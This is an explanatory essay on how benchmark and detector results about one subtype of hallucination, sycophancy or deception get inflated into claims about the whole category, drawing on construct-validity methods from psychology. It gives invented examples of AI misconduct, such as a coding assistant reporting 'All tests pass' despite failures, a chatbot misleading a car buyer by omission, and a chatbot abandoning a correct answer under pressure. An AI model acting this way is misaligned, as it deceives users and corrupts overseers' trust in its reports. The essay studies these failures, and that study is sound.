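# How umbrella failure labels inflate claims about AI alignment mitigations

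## Failure labels, mitigations and what a claim about them asserts

Researchers and companies group the failures of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, under a few familiar labels. "Hallucination" covers false statements that a model presents as fact. "Sycophancy" covers replies that sacrifice accuracy or candor to please the user. "Deception" covers output that misleads people, usually when the model is understood to have had better information. Much of the work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, aims to make these failures rarer.

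Each of these words is an umbrella label that covers several kinds of failure, which may have different causes. A subtype is one of these kinds, defined by how it arises or how it shows up. A mitigation is anything people do to a model or around it to make a failure rarer or to catch it. Researchers often test a mitigation on one subtype and then report the result for the whole label.

### Hallucination

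Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as overconfident, plausible falsehoods. They asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Some authors instead reserve the word for text that contradicts a source document. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, found that only 35% of the papers they audited define hallucination as a confident or plausible error.

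Two invented conversations show how different the causes of hallucinations can be. In one, a user asks when the public library in a small town opened, and the chatbot answers 1931. The true year is 1954. When the user rewords the question, the chatbot answers 1928, then 1940, then 1937, so there is no sign that the model ever learned the date. In the other, a user asks in what year Thomas Edison patented the telephone, and the chatbot replies, "Edison patented the telephone in 1876." When asked in a new conversation who patented the telephone, the same chatbot correctly names Alexander Graham Bell. Both replies count as hallucinations, but the first comes from a missing fact and the second from a false premise in the question.

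People make the second sort of mistake too. Kim and colleagues borrow an example from psychology in which many people, asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, answer "two", though they know the story is about Noah. A language model can make this sort of mistake even when the prompt contains no falsehood. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found that the small model Mistral-7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, then placed it in the Pacific under a prompt that asked for factual answers. Nobody can directly check whether a model holds a fact, so they used its behavior as a proxy, counting a model as holding an answer if it produced that answer in all six of their trial runs.

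### Sycophancy

In ordinary English, a sycophant is a flatterer with something to gain. Nearly all the dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) mention insincere praise, self-interest or both. AI researchers use the term more loosely. They call a model sycophantic if it adapts its output to please users even when the result is flawed or incorrect, according to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025). Most recent work drops the motive, which nobody can observe, and treats sycophancy as a pattern in the text.

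Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether 91 is prime. The chatbot replies that it is not, because 7 times 13 is 91. The user writes, "I'm fairly sure it's prime," and the chatbot answers, "You're right, I apologize. 91 is prime." Another user submits a flat four-line poem about the moon landing and asks for an opinion. The chatbot replies, "This is a stunning piece, and you have a rare gift," and then correctly points out that the poem puts the landing in the wrong year. The chatbot abandoned a correct answer under pressure in the first exchange, whereas in the second it corrected the user's error but praised the poem far more than it deserved.

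Real models can separate the two in the same way. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) note in *Sycophantic Praise* that a model may disagree while praising excessively, or agree without praising at all. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) draws a similar line between "substantive" and "social" sycophancy, and says the social kind can occur without any change in the model's underlying judgment. The label is also applied to replies that hold back deserved criticism. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) includes such replies in its survey of the label's uses.

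### Deception

In everyday speech, to deceive someone is to try to make them believe something one thinks is false. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by language models in nearly the same way, as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate information to create a belief "that the LLM itself considers false". Lying is narrower because it requires a false assertion. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out, people can also deceive by leaving things out.

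A coding assistant might run a test suite, get a log showing three failures, and tell its user, "All tests pass." A used-car dealer's chatbot might have records showing that a car was once in a flood, but answer a buyer's question about the car's condition with "The engine passed inspection last month, and the tires are new." Both of the chatbot's statements are true, but together they mislead the buyer. Checking each sentence against the facts would catch the coding assistant but not the chatbot.

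Whether a model can attempt anything deliberately is disputed. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the question by defining deception by its effects. It counts output as deceptive if the output gives the receiver a belief that conflicts with the system's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the system or could do so.

### Where the labels overlap

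The labels also overlap. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, define deception as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, whatever process produces it. Under that definition, hallucination and sycophancy are both deception. The paper classifies both as "behavioral" deception, a side effect of training, and contrasts them with "strategic" deception, in which a system selects the misleading output because it serves an objective.

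Their example is a chatbot that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have contrary evidence but go along with the user's apparent belief because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. All three causes can produce the same sentence, so a test that scores only the sentence cannot distinguish between them.

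Other authors define deception more narrowly. Chen and colleagues include sycophancy but exclude hallucination, unless the false output becomes more likely when it brings a benefit, keeps recurring and measurably changes what the receiver does. The labeling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exclude a mistaken or miscalculated answer when there is no evidence of deliberately misleading behavior. Those who separate error from deception do so roughly by whether the model "knew better". The invented library date would therefore count as deception under Shi and colleagues' definition but not under the other two. If a method only prevented such errors, the claim that it reduces deception would be true under one paper's definition and false under another's.

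### From a label to a number

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the replies. The failure rate is the share of scored replies that the rule marks as failures, so 120 false answers to 1,000 questions give a rate of 12%. The rate depends heavily on the rule and the items.

A scoring rule that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise can rank a model that guesses above one that admits uncertainty. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70 of 100 questions. A cautious version answers those 70 and replies "I don't know" to the rest. A bolder version also guesses at the other 30 and gets 5 right. The bolder version wins 75 to 70, even though it made 25 false statements and the cautious version made none. Kalai and colleagues argue that most leading benchmarks score this way and so reward guessing. If an analyst counted every lost point as a hallucination,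 the cautious version would have a hallucination rate of 30% without having made any false statements.

Tests for sycophancy often have no answer key, so researchers may use a second language model as a judge. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) includes instructions for such a judge to score a reply from 1 to 5 by how far it agrees with, validates or reinforces the user's viewpoint. A reply that rejected the viewpoint but called the user a genius could get the lowest score, because the definition doesn't cover praise for the user's talents. In other tests, researchers ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, or give the model a made-up user biography and check whether its answers shift to match. Batzner and colleagues found five distinct approaches in the studies they reviewed, all labelled sycophancy.

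The choice of items can matter even more. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 41.9% of the replies that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave to moral-reasoning items, but in only 0.3% of its replies to chemistry items. The same model would therefore have a rate of about 21% on a benchmark split evenly between the two, and about 4.5% on one with nine chemistry items for every moral-reasoning item.

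### The main kinds of mitigation

The simplest mitigation is prompting, which adds instructions to the text that the model receives. Simhi and colleagues, for instance, put a request for answers "that are entirely factual and precise" before each question. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on chosen examples or rewards, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behavior. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and gives the model documents to use, such as search results or a company's records. This can supply a date the model lacks, but it offers no obvious protection against a chatbot that flatters users about their poetry.

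Some other methods work inside the model. Each layer of a model turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations, and steering changes these numbers while the model runs. In one common recipe, researchers average the activations over replies that show a behavior and subtract the average over replies that do not. The result is a direction in the space of activations. When the method works, adding a multiple of this direction to the activations makes the behavior more frequent, and subtracting it makes the behavior less frequent. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used directions of this kind to increase or decrease sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise independently.

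Detectors are meant to catch a failure without changing the model. Some read only the output, while others use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's activations. A typical probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers set the weights using examples they have already labeled, for instance as true and false answers. The probe can therefore only pick up whatever distinguished those examples, which may not be the property its name suggests. A detector also makes nothing safer until somebody decides whether to block a flagged reply, send it to a person, or have the model try again.

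Detectors are usually scored by AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that the detector scores a random failure above a random non-failure. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Vennemeyer and colleagues report 0.919 for their measure of excessive praise against human labels, compared with 0.700 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 acting as a general-purpose judge. A detector with a high AUC may still be of limited use in practice if failures are rare, because most of its alarms can be false. If 10 replies in 1,000 are failures, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will find 8 failures and raise about 50 false alarms.

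### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose a team writes 500 questions like the one about Edison and the telephone, each with a false premise about a fact that the model can state when asked plainly. The model accepts the premise in 100 of them, and in 40 after the team adds an instruction to the prompt. The team reports that its instruction "reduces hallucination by 60%". That claim could mean any of three things.

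It could be a test-level claim that the failure rate fell from 20% to 8% on these 500 questions under this scoring rule. The team has observed this directly, though the rates vary somewhat between runs.

The claim could be about the whole subtype, that the instruction makes the model less likely to accept false premises in general, including ones the team didn't think of. Supporting this claim requires inferring from a sample to a population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, formally distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the expected score on the wider population of similar questions. It estimates the two separately. The inference can fail if the 500 questions are too few or too alike,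 but statisticians have methods for addressing that problem.

Most readers would take the announcement as a category-level claim, meaning that the instruction reduces everything the word "hallucination" covers. That includes the invented library date, which the team never tested. Adding 5,000 more questions about Edison and the telephone would not help, because they would only enlarge the sample for the kind of failure the team had already tested.

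The size of the gap depends on the mix of failures. If each subtype *i* makes up a share *s*ᵢ of all failures, and the mitigation cuts that subtype by a fraction *r*ᵢ, the overall reduction is the sum of the products *s*ᵢ*r*ᵢ. Suppose that 30 of every 100 hallucinations in ordinary use come from false premises and 70 from missing facts. An instruction that removes 60% of the false-premise errors and none of the others leaves 82, a reduction of 18%. If the instruction also made the model more likely to guess when it lacks the facts, and this raised those errors by 30%, the total would rise to 103, even though the improvement measured on the 500 questions would still be 60%.

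The same ambiguity affects detectors. A probe's high AUC on coding assistants that misreport their test results can become the claim that the probe "detects deception". Testing every subtype under a label would settle such cases, but few labels have an agreed list of subtypes. The question from here on is what lesser evidence would justify extending a claim about a test to the whole category.

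## How a result about one subtype becomes a claim about the whole category

Researchers usually extend a result from one subtype to the whole category gradually, through ordinary decisions about what to define, test, tune and report. Most of these decisions add an unstated assumption. An invented project on sycophancy shows where these assumptions enter.

### From a definition to a headline

A team wants to reduce sycophancy in a chatbot. The team's definition covers giving up a correct answer under pressure, overpraising weak work and holding back criticism that the user needs. Definitions this broad are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 61.2% of the definitions described a composite of several parts. A broad definition does no harm by itself, because grouping behaviors under one word doesn't imply that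 they will respond to the same treatment.

The team then writes 1,000 test items, of which 800 push back on correct answers, 100 ask for an opinion on weak work, and 100 call for criticism. Most are of the first kind because a short script can check whether the chatbot drops a correct answer to an arithmetic question, whereas deciding whether praise is excessive takes a person or another model. Real research is similarly skewed. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with models openly giving in on checkable claims, and only one dealt with subtler deference, such as lowering standards to suit a user. Among the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with a reference answer. Anyone who reads the team's total score as the chatbot's level of sycophancy assumes that the test items reflect the mix of situations in which people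 use the chatbot.

Next, the team tries 20 fine-tuning recipes and keeps the one with the fewest failures. Since four fifths of the items test pushback, that recipe probably works well on pushback. Bean and colleagues describe the same effect on a larger scale, where researchers competing on a popular benchmark end up selecting techniques that suit that particular task. If the team expects its recipe to reduce flattery too, it assumes that the subtypes share a cause, or at least that the recipe acts on each cause.

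The chatbot failed 200 of the 1,000 items before fine-tuning and 80 afterwards, so the team reports a 60% reduction. Pooling subtypes like this is normal. Most of the hallucination papers that Kim and colleagues audited measure a single error rate. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, give the example of HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, which reports one attack success rate across many kinds of harm. In the invented project, the pooled figure again depends on the test being representative, because the 800/100/100 split determines how much each subtype counts, and a reader who sees only the 60% can't undo that weighting.

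Pooled rates can also hide what kind of failure a model has. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, asked three models multiple-choice questions in six languages, challenged their answers and recorded how often the answers changed. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in about 65% of trials on one dataset, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so in 52% on another. The usual sycophancy rate counts a change whether the original answer was right or wrong, but nearly two thirds of the answers Llama changed had been wrong, whereas more than half of those Qwen changed had been correct.

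Finally, the team announces that its method "cuts sycophancy by 60%". The data support this only if readers take "sycophancy" to mean what it does in the team's results, which is failures on these 1,000 items. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) points out that people understand a word like "reasoning" as they would if it described a human, and so expect related abilities to come with it. Similarly, according to *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026), people assume that the top model on a "language understanding" benchmark is the best at understanding language, though such models often do worse than others in deployment.

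The wording can widen again when other people cite the result. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, separates what a source directly measures, what its authors infer, and what the survey uses it to support.

### How the mix of cases changes the result

The same kind of weighted sum that applied to the false-premise instruction gives the cut on a benchmark as well as the cut in use. For each subtype *k*, let *b*ₖ be its share of the benchmark items and *u*ₖ its share of the situations that come up in use. Let *f*ₖ be the rate at which the model fails in that subtype before the fix, and *d*ₖ the proportion of those failures that the fix removes. Then:

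measured cut = Σ *b*ₖ*f*ₖ*d*ₖ / Σ *b*ₖ*f*ₖ

cut in use = Σ *u*ₖ*f*ₖ*d*ₖ / Σ *u*ₖ*f*ₖ

The bottom of each fraction is the overall failure rate before the fix, and the top is the part the fix removes. The two formulas differ only in their weights.

Suppose the invented chatbot fails 20% of the time in each subtype, and the team's recipe removes 75% of the failures under pushback but has no effect on failures involving praise or criticism. Suppose also that users mostly bring the chatbot their own work and plans, so the mix in use is 20% pushback, 40% praise and 40% criticism instead of 80/10/10.

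| Subtype | Benchmark items | Failures before | Failures after | Situations in use | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 800 | 160 | 40 | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Excessive praise | 100 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| Withheld criticism | 100 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 1,000 | 200 | 170 |

The benchmark shows a cut of 60%, while users get a cut of 15%.

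If the recipe also made the chatbot withhold criticism a quarter more often, the benchmark result would fall by 2.5 points to 57.5%, and the result in use would fall by 10 points to 5%. The team might put the 2.5-point drop down to noise.

A subtype with no items in the benchmark drops out of the first formula. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar for easy and hard questions. If a benchmark leaves out a range of difficulty, an improvement confined to that range can go undetected however many times researchers rerun the test. The paper also limits how far a benchmark with the wrong mix of difficulty can misstate the difference between two models, provided that difference changes gradually as questions get harder. Subtypes don't lie on a scale, so knowing a recipe's effect on one, such as answers under pushback, puts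 no similar limit on its effect on another, such as praise.

One remedy is to replace the benchmark's weights with weights based on actual use, as *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends. Yu and colleagues tried this with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, multiplying its failure rate for each kind of harmful request by how often such requests appear in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused similar shares of the benchmark's self-harm prompts (97.8%) and hateful or toxic prompts (95.1%), but the weighted estimates were about 11 and 69 failures per million queries, respectively. These estimates still assume that the model fails as often on users' requests as on the benchmark's, though the benchmark's may be harder or easier.

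Reweighting also requires a separate *d*ₖ for each subtype, and the values can differ widely. *HACK* (2025) reports a steering method that corrected about 20% of hallucinations when the model seemed to know the answer and about 6% when it did not.

### Three ways a better score can mislead

In the simplest case, a pooled score improves while one subtype gets worse. *PRISM* (2026) found this pattern after fine-tuning a model on reasoning data. The fine-tuning reduced reasoning errors more than any other approach tested, but the model became clearly worse on items that tested its knowledge or its ability to follow instructions.

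Pokharel and Agrawal saw a smaller effect of this kind when they recast each question as if the model were evaluating a third party instead of replying to the user. They had sorted their trials into four groups by whether the model's first answer was correct and whether the model changed it under pressure. The new framing lowered the rate of changed answers by 4 to 7 percentage points in three groups but raised it by 7 points in the fourth, where the model had been wrong and had kept its answer. This increase wasn't clearly harmful, since models that changed a wrong answer in the original trials landed on the right one 40–45% of the time.

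A detector's score can also mislead when it includes cases outside the definition. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong or missing answers, of which 60 are "I don't know" and 40 are confident errors. A detector flags 57 of the "I don't know" answers and 10 of the confident errors. It catches 67% of hallucinations if its developers count all 100 answers as hallucinations, but 25% if they count only the confident errors.

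Kim and colleagues found this tendency in real detectors. They tested seven that rely on signs of uncertainty and give each reply a hallucination score between 0 and 1. The detectors varied a lot, but their average score was highest, at 0.61, for replies in which the model expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues don't count these replies as hallucinations, and they least needed flagging. The average was 0.54 for confident errors that persisted under every rewording of the question, and 0.43 for those that some rewording corrected.

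An automated verifier can add cases that don't belong in the category. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an audit of 606 flagged hallucinations confirmed only 284. Another 235 were verifier mistakes, and the remaining 87 came from differences between sources or versions. A change of style that avoided the verifier's mistakes could therefore remove up to 39% of the flags without removing any hallucinations.

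In an extreme case, a detector can score well without distinguishing safe behavior from unsafe behavior at all. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, which tests whether models can identify unsafe records of an AI agent's actions. Its headline score is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe records caught. If a fraction *p* of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so this model would score 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, even though those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

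A fix can also suppress one form of a behavior and bring out another. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with disputes in which one party was the user. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 normally favored the user. When researchers told it not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user, strongly enough to change the odds of its verdict by a factor of almost 400. If they had measured only favoritism toward the user, the instruction would have looked completely successful.

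*Beacon* (2025) calls this pattern "whack-a-mole", though its own example only partly fits the name. Llama 3.1 8B's most common error was being swayed by emotional framing, so the researchers instructed it to resist that. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 79%, and it began making a new kind of error, marking replies down for their tone. But errors from emotional framing also increased, from 62.5% of all errors to 68.75% of a larger total, so the instruction didn't suppress the error it targeted.

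Replacing one type of failure with another is sometimes an improvement. Kim and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong and sorted them by how it responded to different wordings and instructions. When the instructions did not invite the model to admit uncertainty, it was confidently wrong every time on 36% of the questions. When an instruction allowed "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and the share on which the model expressed uncertainty at least once rose from 2% to 32%. The model had not learned any new facts, but most users would rather hear "I don't know" than a confident falsehood.

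### Overfitting, new domains and more capable models

Ordinary overfitting can also make a benchmark result look better than it is, but testing on new items of the same kind exposes it. If the team's recipe had only fitted the quirks of its 800 pushback items, the 75% cut would shrink on 800 new ones. Bean and colleagues cite GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems, where models do significantly worse on new questions written in the same style. But in the invented example, new pushback items would confirm the 75% cut and leave the gap between 60% and 15% unchanged.

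A method may also work in one domain and not in another, even within a single subtype. On one of Pokharel and Agrawal's datasets, Qwen abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English but only 10% in Japanese, though the questions and the definition of the failure were the same. A fix tested only in English could therefore work less well in other languages even if the label is clear, and the remedy would be to test more languages.

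A higher score on a safety benchmark may reflect general capability rather than work on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had an 81.2% correlation with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and report progress on truthfulness without having done anything specifically to improve it. The progress might be real, and might even extend to every subtype, but the developer would be crediting the wrong cause.

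Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −66.8% between capability and resistance to sycophancy, so the more capable models in their sample tended to be more sycophantic. If a developer pooled tests of truthfulness and sycophancy under "honesty", a gain in truthfulness that came from capability could hide a rise in sycophancy.

The scoring rule also matters. Wang and colleagues found that F1 scores on R-Judge correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of safe records that models correctly recognized as safe correlated with MMLU scores at only 0.16.

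Researchers can check for this by measuring ability separately. One of Pokharel and Agrawal's fixes was to have the model translate each question into English, reason in English and then reply in the original language. On one dataset, this raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy when it wasn't under pressure from 79.5% to 87.8%, so some of the fix's benefit there may have come from greater competence. On the other, that accuracy slipped from 77.0% to 76.2%, but the model abandoned its correct answers 18 percentage points less often, which better knowledge of the answers can't explain.

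### When one fix covers several causes

A claim about a whole category can be true even when the category contains failures with different causes, because those failures can have the same fix. A chatbot that looked up every factual answer could give the right year for the small-town library and the right inventor of the telephone, even though the first error came from a missing fact and the second from a false premise.

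The instruction to reason in English made answers change less often in all four groups, although Pokharel and Agrawal had expected that a fix for one type of failure might not help another, or might make it worse. Choosing the best fix for each group improved on the best single fix by at most 0.39 percentage points.

In the formulas, if every *d*ₖ has the same value, the measured cut and the cut in use both equal that value, whatever the mix. A lopsided benchmark distorts the result only when the fix works better on some subtypes than on others. The measured cut can also be too low. A recipe that removed 75% of withheld criticism and had no effect on the other subtypes would show a cut of 7.5% on the team's benchmark and 30% in use.

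Even when subtypes share a cause, a fix for one may not work on the others. In Ye and colleagues' survey of 106 experts, 88.7% agreed that training on human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. Changing that training might reduce several forms of sycophancy at once, but a filter that catches reversed answers after the model writes them would not reduce flattery.

A category-level claim is inflated, then, when the people making it assume that a fix for one subtype works on others without testing this. The claim may still be true. The opposite mistake is to treat a poor score on another subtype as proof that a fix failed to transfer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes designed to reduce sycophancy. Ye and colleagues contrast this with results from ELEPHANT, a benchmark of validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing in advice, on which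 GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic. Those results show that a problem remained, but not whether OpenAI's changes had made it smaller. Measuring that would require running ELEPHANT on the model with and without the changes.

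## What would justify a category-level claim: construct validity and whether tests with the same label agree

Researchers can rarely test a mitigation on every subtype under a label, so most category-level claims are inferred from the tests they did run. Psychologists have long made the same kind of inference, using people's test answers to measure properties they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. They call such a property a construct, and they call the specific test and scoring rule used to measure it an operationalization. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct. Honesty and sycophancy are also constructs, so interpreting a model's score on a sycophancy test as a measure of sycophancy requires the same kind of evidence.

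### From a prediction to a construct

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain construct validity with an invented test called X. Scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.) If a psychologist claims only that X predicts sweating in this situation, the correlation is enough evidence.

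Suppose the psychologist then says that X measures proneness to anxiety. A critic could reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. Only a different kind of data could settle this. In the example, X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt a student's thinking. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims. These are the results we would expect from a test of anxiety, whereas a test of ambition should correlate somewhat with career aims.

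The claim that an instruction "reduces hallucination by 60%" makes the same jump. It needs evidence from situations quite different from the false-premise questions because, as Cronbach and Meehl point out, successful predictions about diverse behaviors count for more than predictions about similar ones.

A construct's nomological network is the set of relations researchers expect it to have. The network for anxiety might include the expectations that anxious people sweat under threat and that others see them as tense. The construct gets its meaning from these expectations, so a researcher who can't say what else should be true of a sycophantic model has no way to check whether a test measures sycophancy.

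A test can also support one conclusion and not another. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." This idea is central to the psychologist Samuel Messick's influential 1989 account, which treats validity as a property of a score's interpretation. In AI, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, to be generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but ask for more clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning".

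Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) apply this principle to AI evaluation more generally. They argue that validity depends on the claim a score is supposed to support, and that broader claims need stronger evidence, according to Khan and Hadfield-Menell's summary in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026).

### One name for several things

Two psychologists may both study "aggressiveness", one meaning open assault on other people and the other including repressed hostility. Cronbach and Meehl note that evidence that a test measures aggressiveness in the broader sense can convince the first psychologist that it does not measure aggressiveness at all. Neither has made a mistake, but a reader who combined their results would be making one. Psychologists call this the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name. (The opposite mistake,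 taking one thing for two because it has two names, is the jangle fallacy.)

A framework by Hanna Wallach and colleagues (2025) helps locate where the jingle fallacy enters an AI evaluation. Branford and Kraft (2026) describe its four levels in *The Benchmark Trap*. The background concept is everything different people mean by a term. The systematized concept is the definition researchers choose for a particular purpose. The measurement instrument is the test they build from that definition, and the measurements are the scores it produces. Their example is mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to measure it to find out how accurate a model will be in an application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare the model with people.

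The background concept of sycophancy includes flattery, caving in under pressure and much else. A team that systematizes it as "abandoning a correct answer after the user disagrees" may build a sound test, but readers will understand a headline about "sycophancy" in the broader background sense.

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark authors do this groundwork. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each. Pairs of reviewers coded 46 articles independently, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are somewhat rough.

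Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. Alignment benchmarks often have this problem with terms such as "harmlessness". Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which might look better or worse.

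### Reading a table of correlations

Two tests that measure the same construct should agree. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity. But two questionnaires might agree only because some people tick "yes" to everything, so Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, also ask for discriminant validity, meaning that tests of different constructs agree less than tests of the same one.

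Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait, the property its designers want to measure, and a method, the way they measure it. To separate the two, a researcher measures at least two traits with at least two methods and correlates all the results. According to Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske developed this approach partly to provide a practical procedure, which the nomological network lacked.

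One of their examples uses data on people's knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, with questions in both words and pictures:

| | Mechanical, words | Electrical, words | Mechanical, pictures | Electrical, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, words | (0.89) | | | |
| Electrical, words | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Mechanical, pictures | 0.61 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Electrical, pictures | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 | (0.67) |

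The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which show how well each test agrees with itself. The evidence for convergent validity is the correlation between tests of the same subject in different formats, which is 0.61 for mechanical facts and 0.51 for electrical facts. Both are well above zero and exceed 0.45 and 0.49, the correlations between tests that share neither subject nor format, though only slightly for electrical facts.

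The tests do worse on a stricter comparison. Mechanical and electrical knowledge correlate at 0.63 when both tests use words and at 0.64 when both use pictures. Both figures are higher than 0.61 and 0.51, so two tests in the same format agree slightly more than two tests of the same subject. Someone who saw only the 0.61 would probably think the mechanical test had done well. Campbell and Fiske also check whether the pattern of correlations among traits is the same for every method, but that check requires at least three traits.

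The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variation in these scores came from something common to all four tests, a little over 21% from the format and a little over 11% from the subject. The common part might be general workshop experience, familiarity with multiple-choice tests or conscientiousness, and nothing in the table distinguishes between these explanations. Campbell and Fiske say that only methods that differ more and traits that are more independent would help.

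A similar table for language models could cross sycophancy and hallucination with multiple-choice questions and free-text replies graded by another model. Each language model would take the place of a person. If the two sycophancy tests agreed less than the two multiple-choice tests, the format would explain much of the variation in scores that the labels seem to explain.

Tests can also fail by correlating too strongly with tests of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic case is Robert Thorndike's 1930s study of a test of "social intelligence". Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of a mental alertness test that used different methods. These results gave no support for treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

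Cronbach and Meehl show how to quantify the overlap between a test and something it isn't meant to measure. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in its scores is irrelevant to creativity. If truthfulness were likewise defined as independent of capability, TruthfulQA's 81.2% correlation with general capability would make about 66% of the variation in its scores irrelevant to truthfulness. But many people would expect a model that knows more to say more true things.

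When two tests with the same name disagree, the correlation alone cannot show why. One or both may be poor measures. Campbell and Fiske add that the trait may not be "a functional unity" and that each test may measure a different tendency. In that case, the tests may be fine and the label too broad.

### One cause behind many signs, or a sum of parts

These comparisons assume that one underlying property causes the answers. If dominance is a general tendency, for instance, people who report one kind of dominant behavior should be more likely to report others. Statisticians call this kind of construct reflective because the answers reflect a common cause. A formative construct is an index that adds up separate parts, which may be only weakly related.

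*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the Apgar score as an example of a measure whose parts need not correlate. Doctors and midwives use it to assess newborns, giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin color. Even if these five scores were unrelated across a thousand babies, staff could still use the total to tell which babies need help.

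A formative score needs to cover all its parts. Dropping breathing from the Apgar score would change what it measures and make it dangerous to use, whereas dropping one question from a long dominance questionnaire only makes it a little less precise. The same is true of treatments, since one that only improves a baby's color could raise the total by two points without helping a baby who can't breathe.

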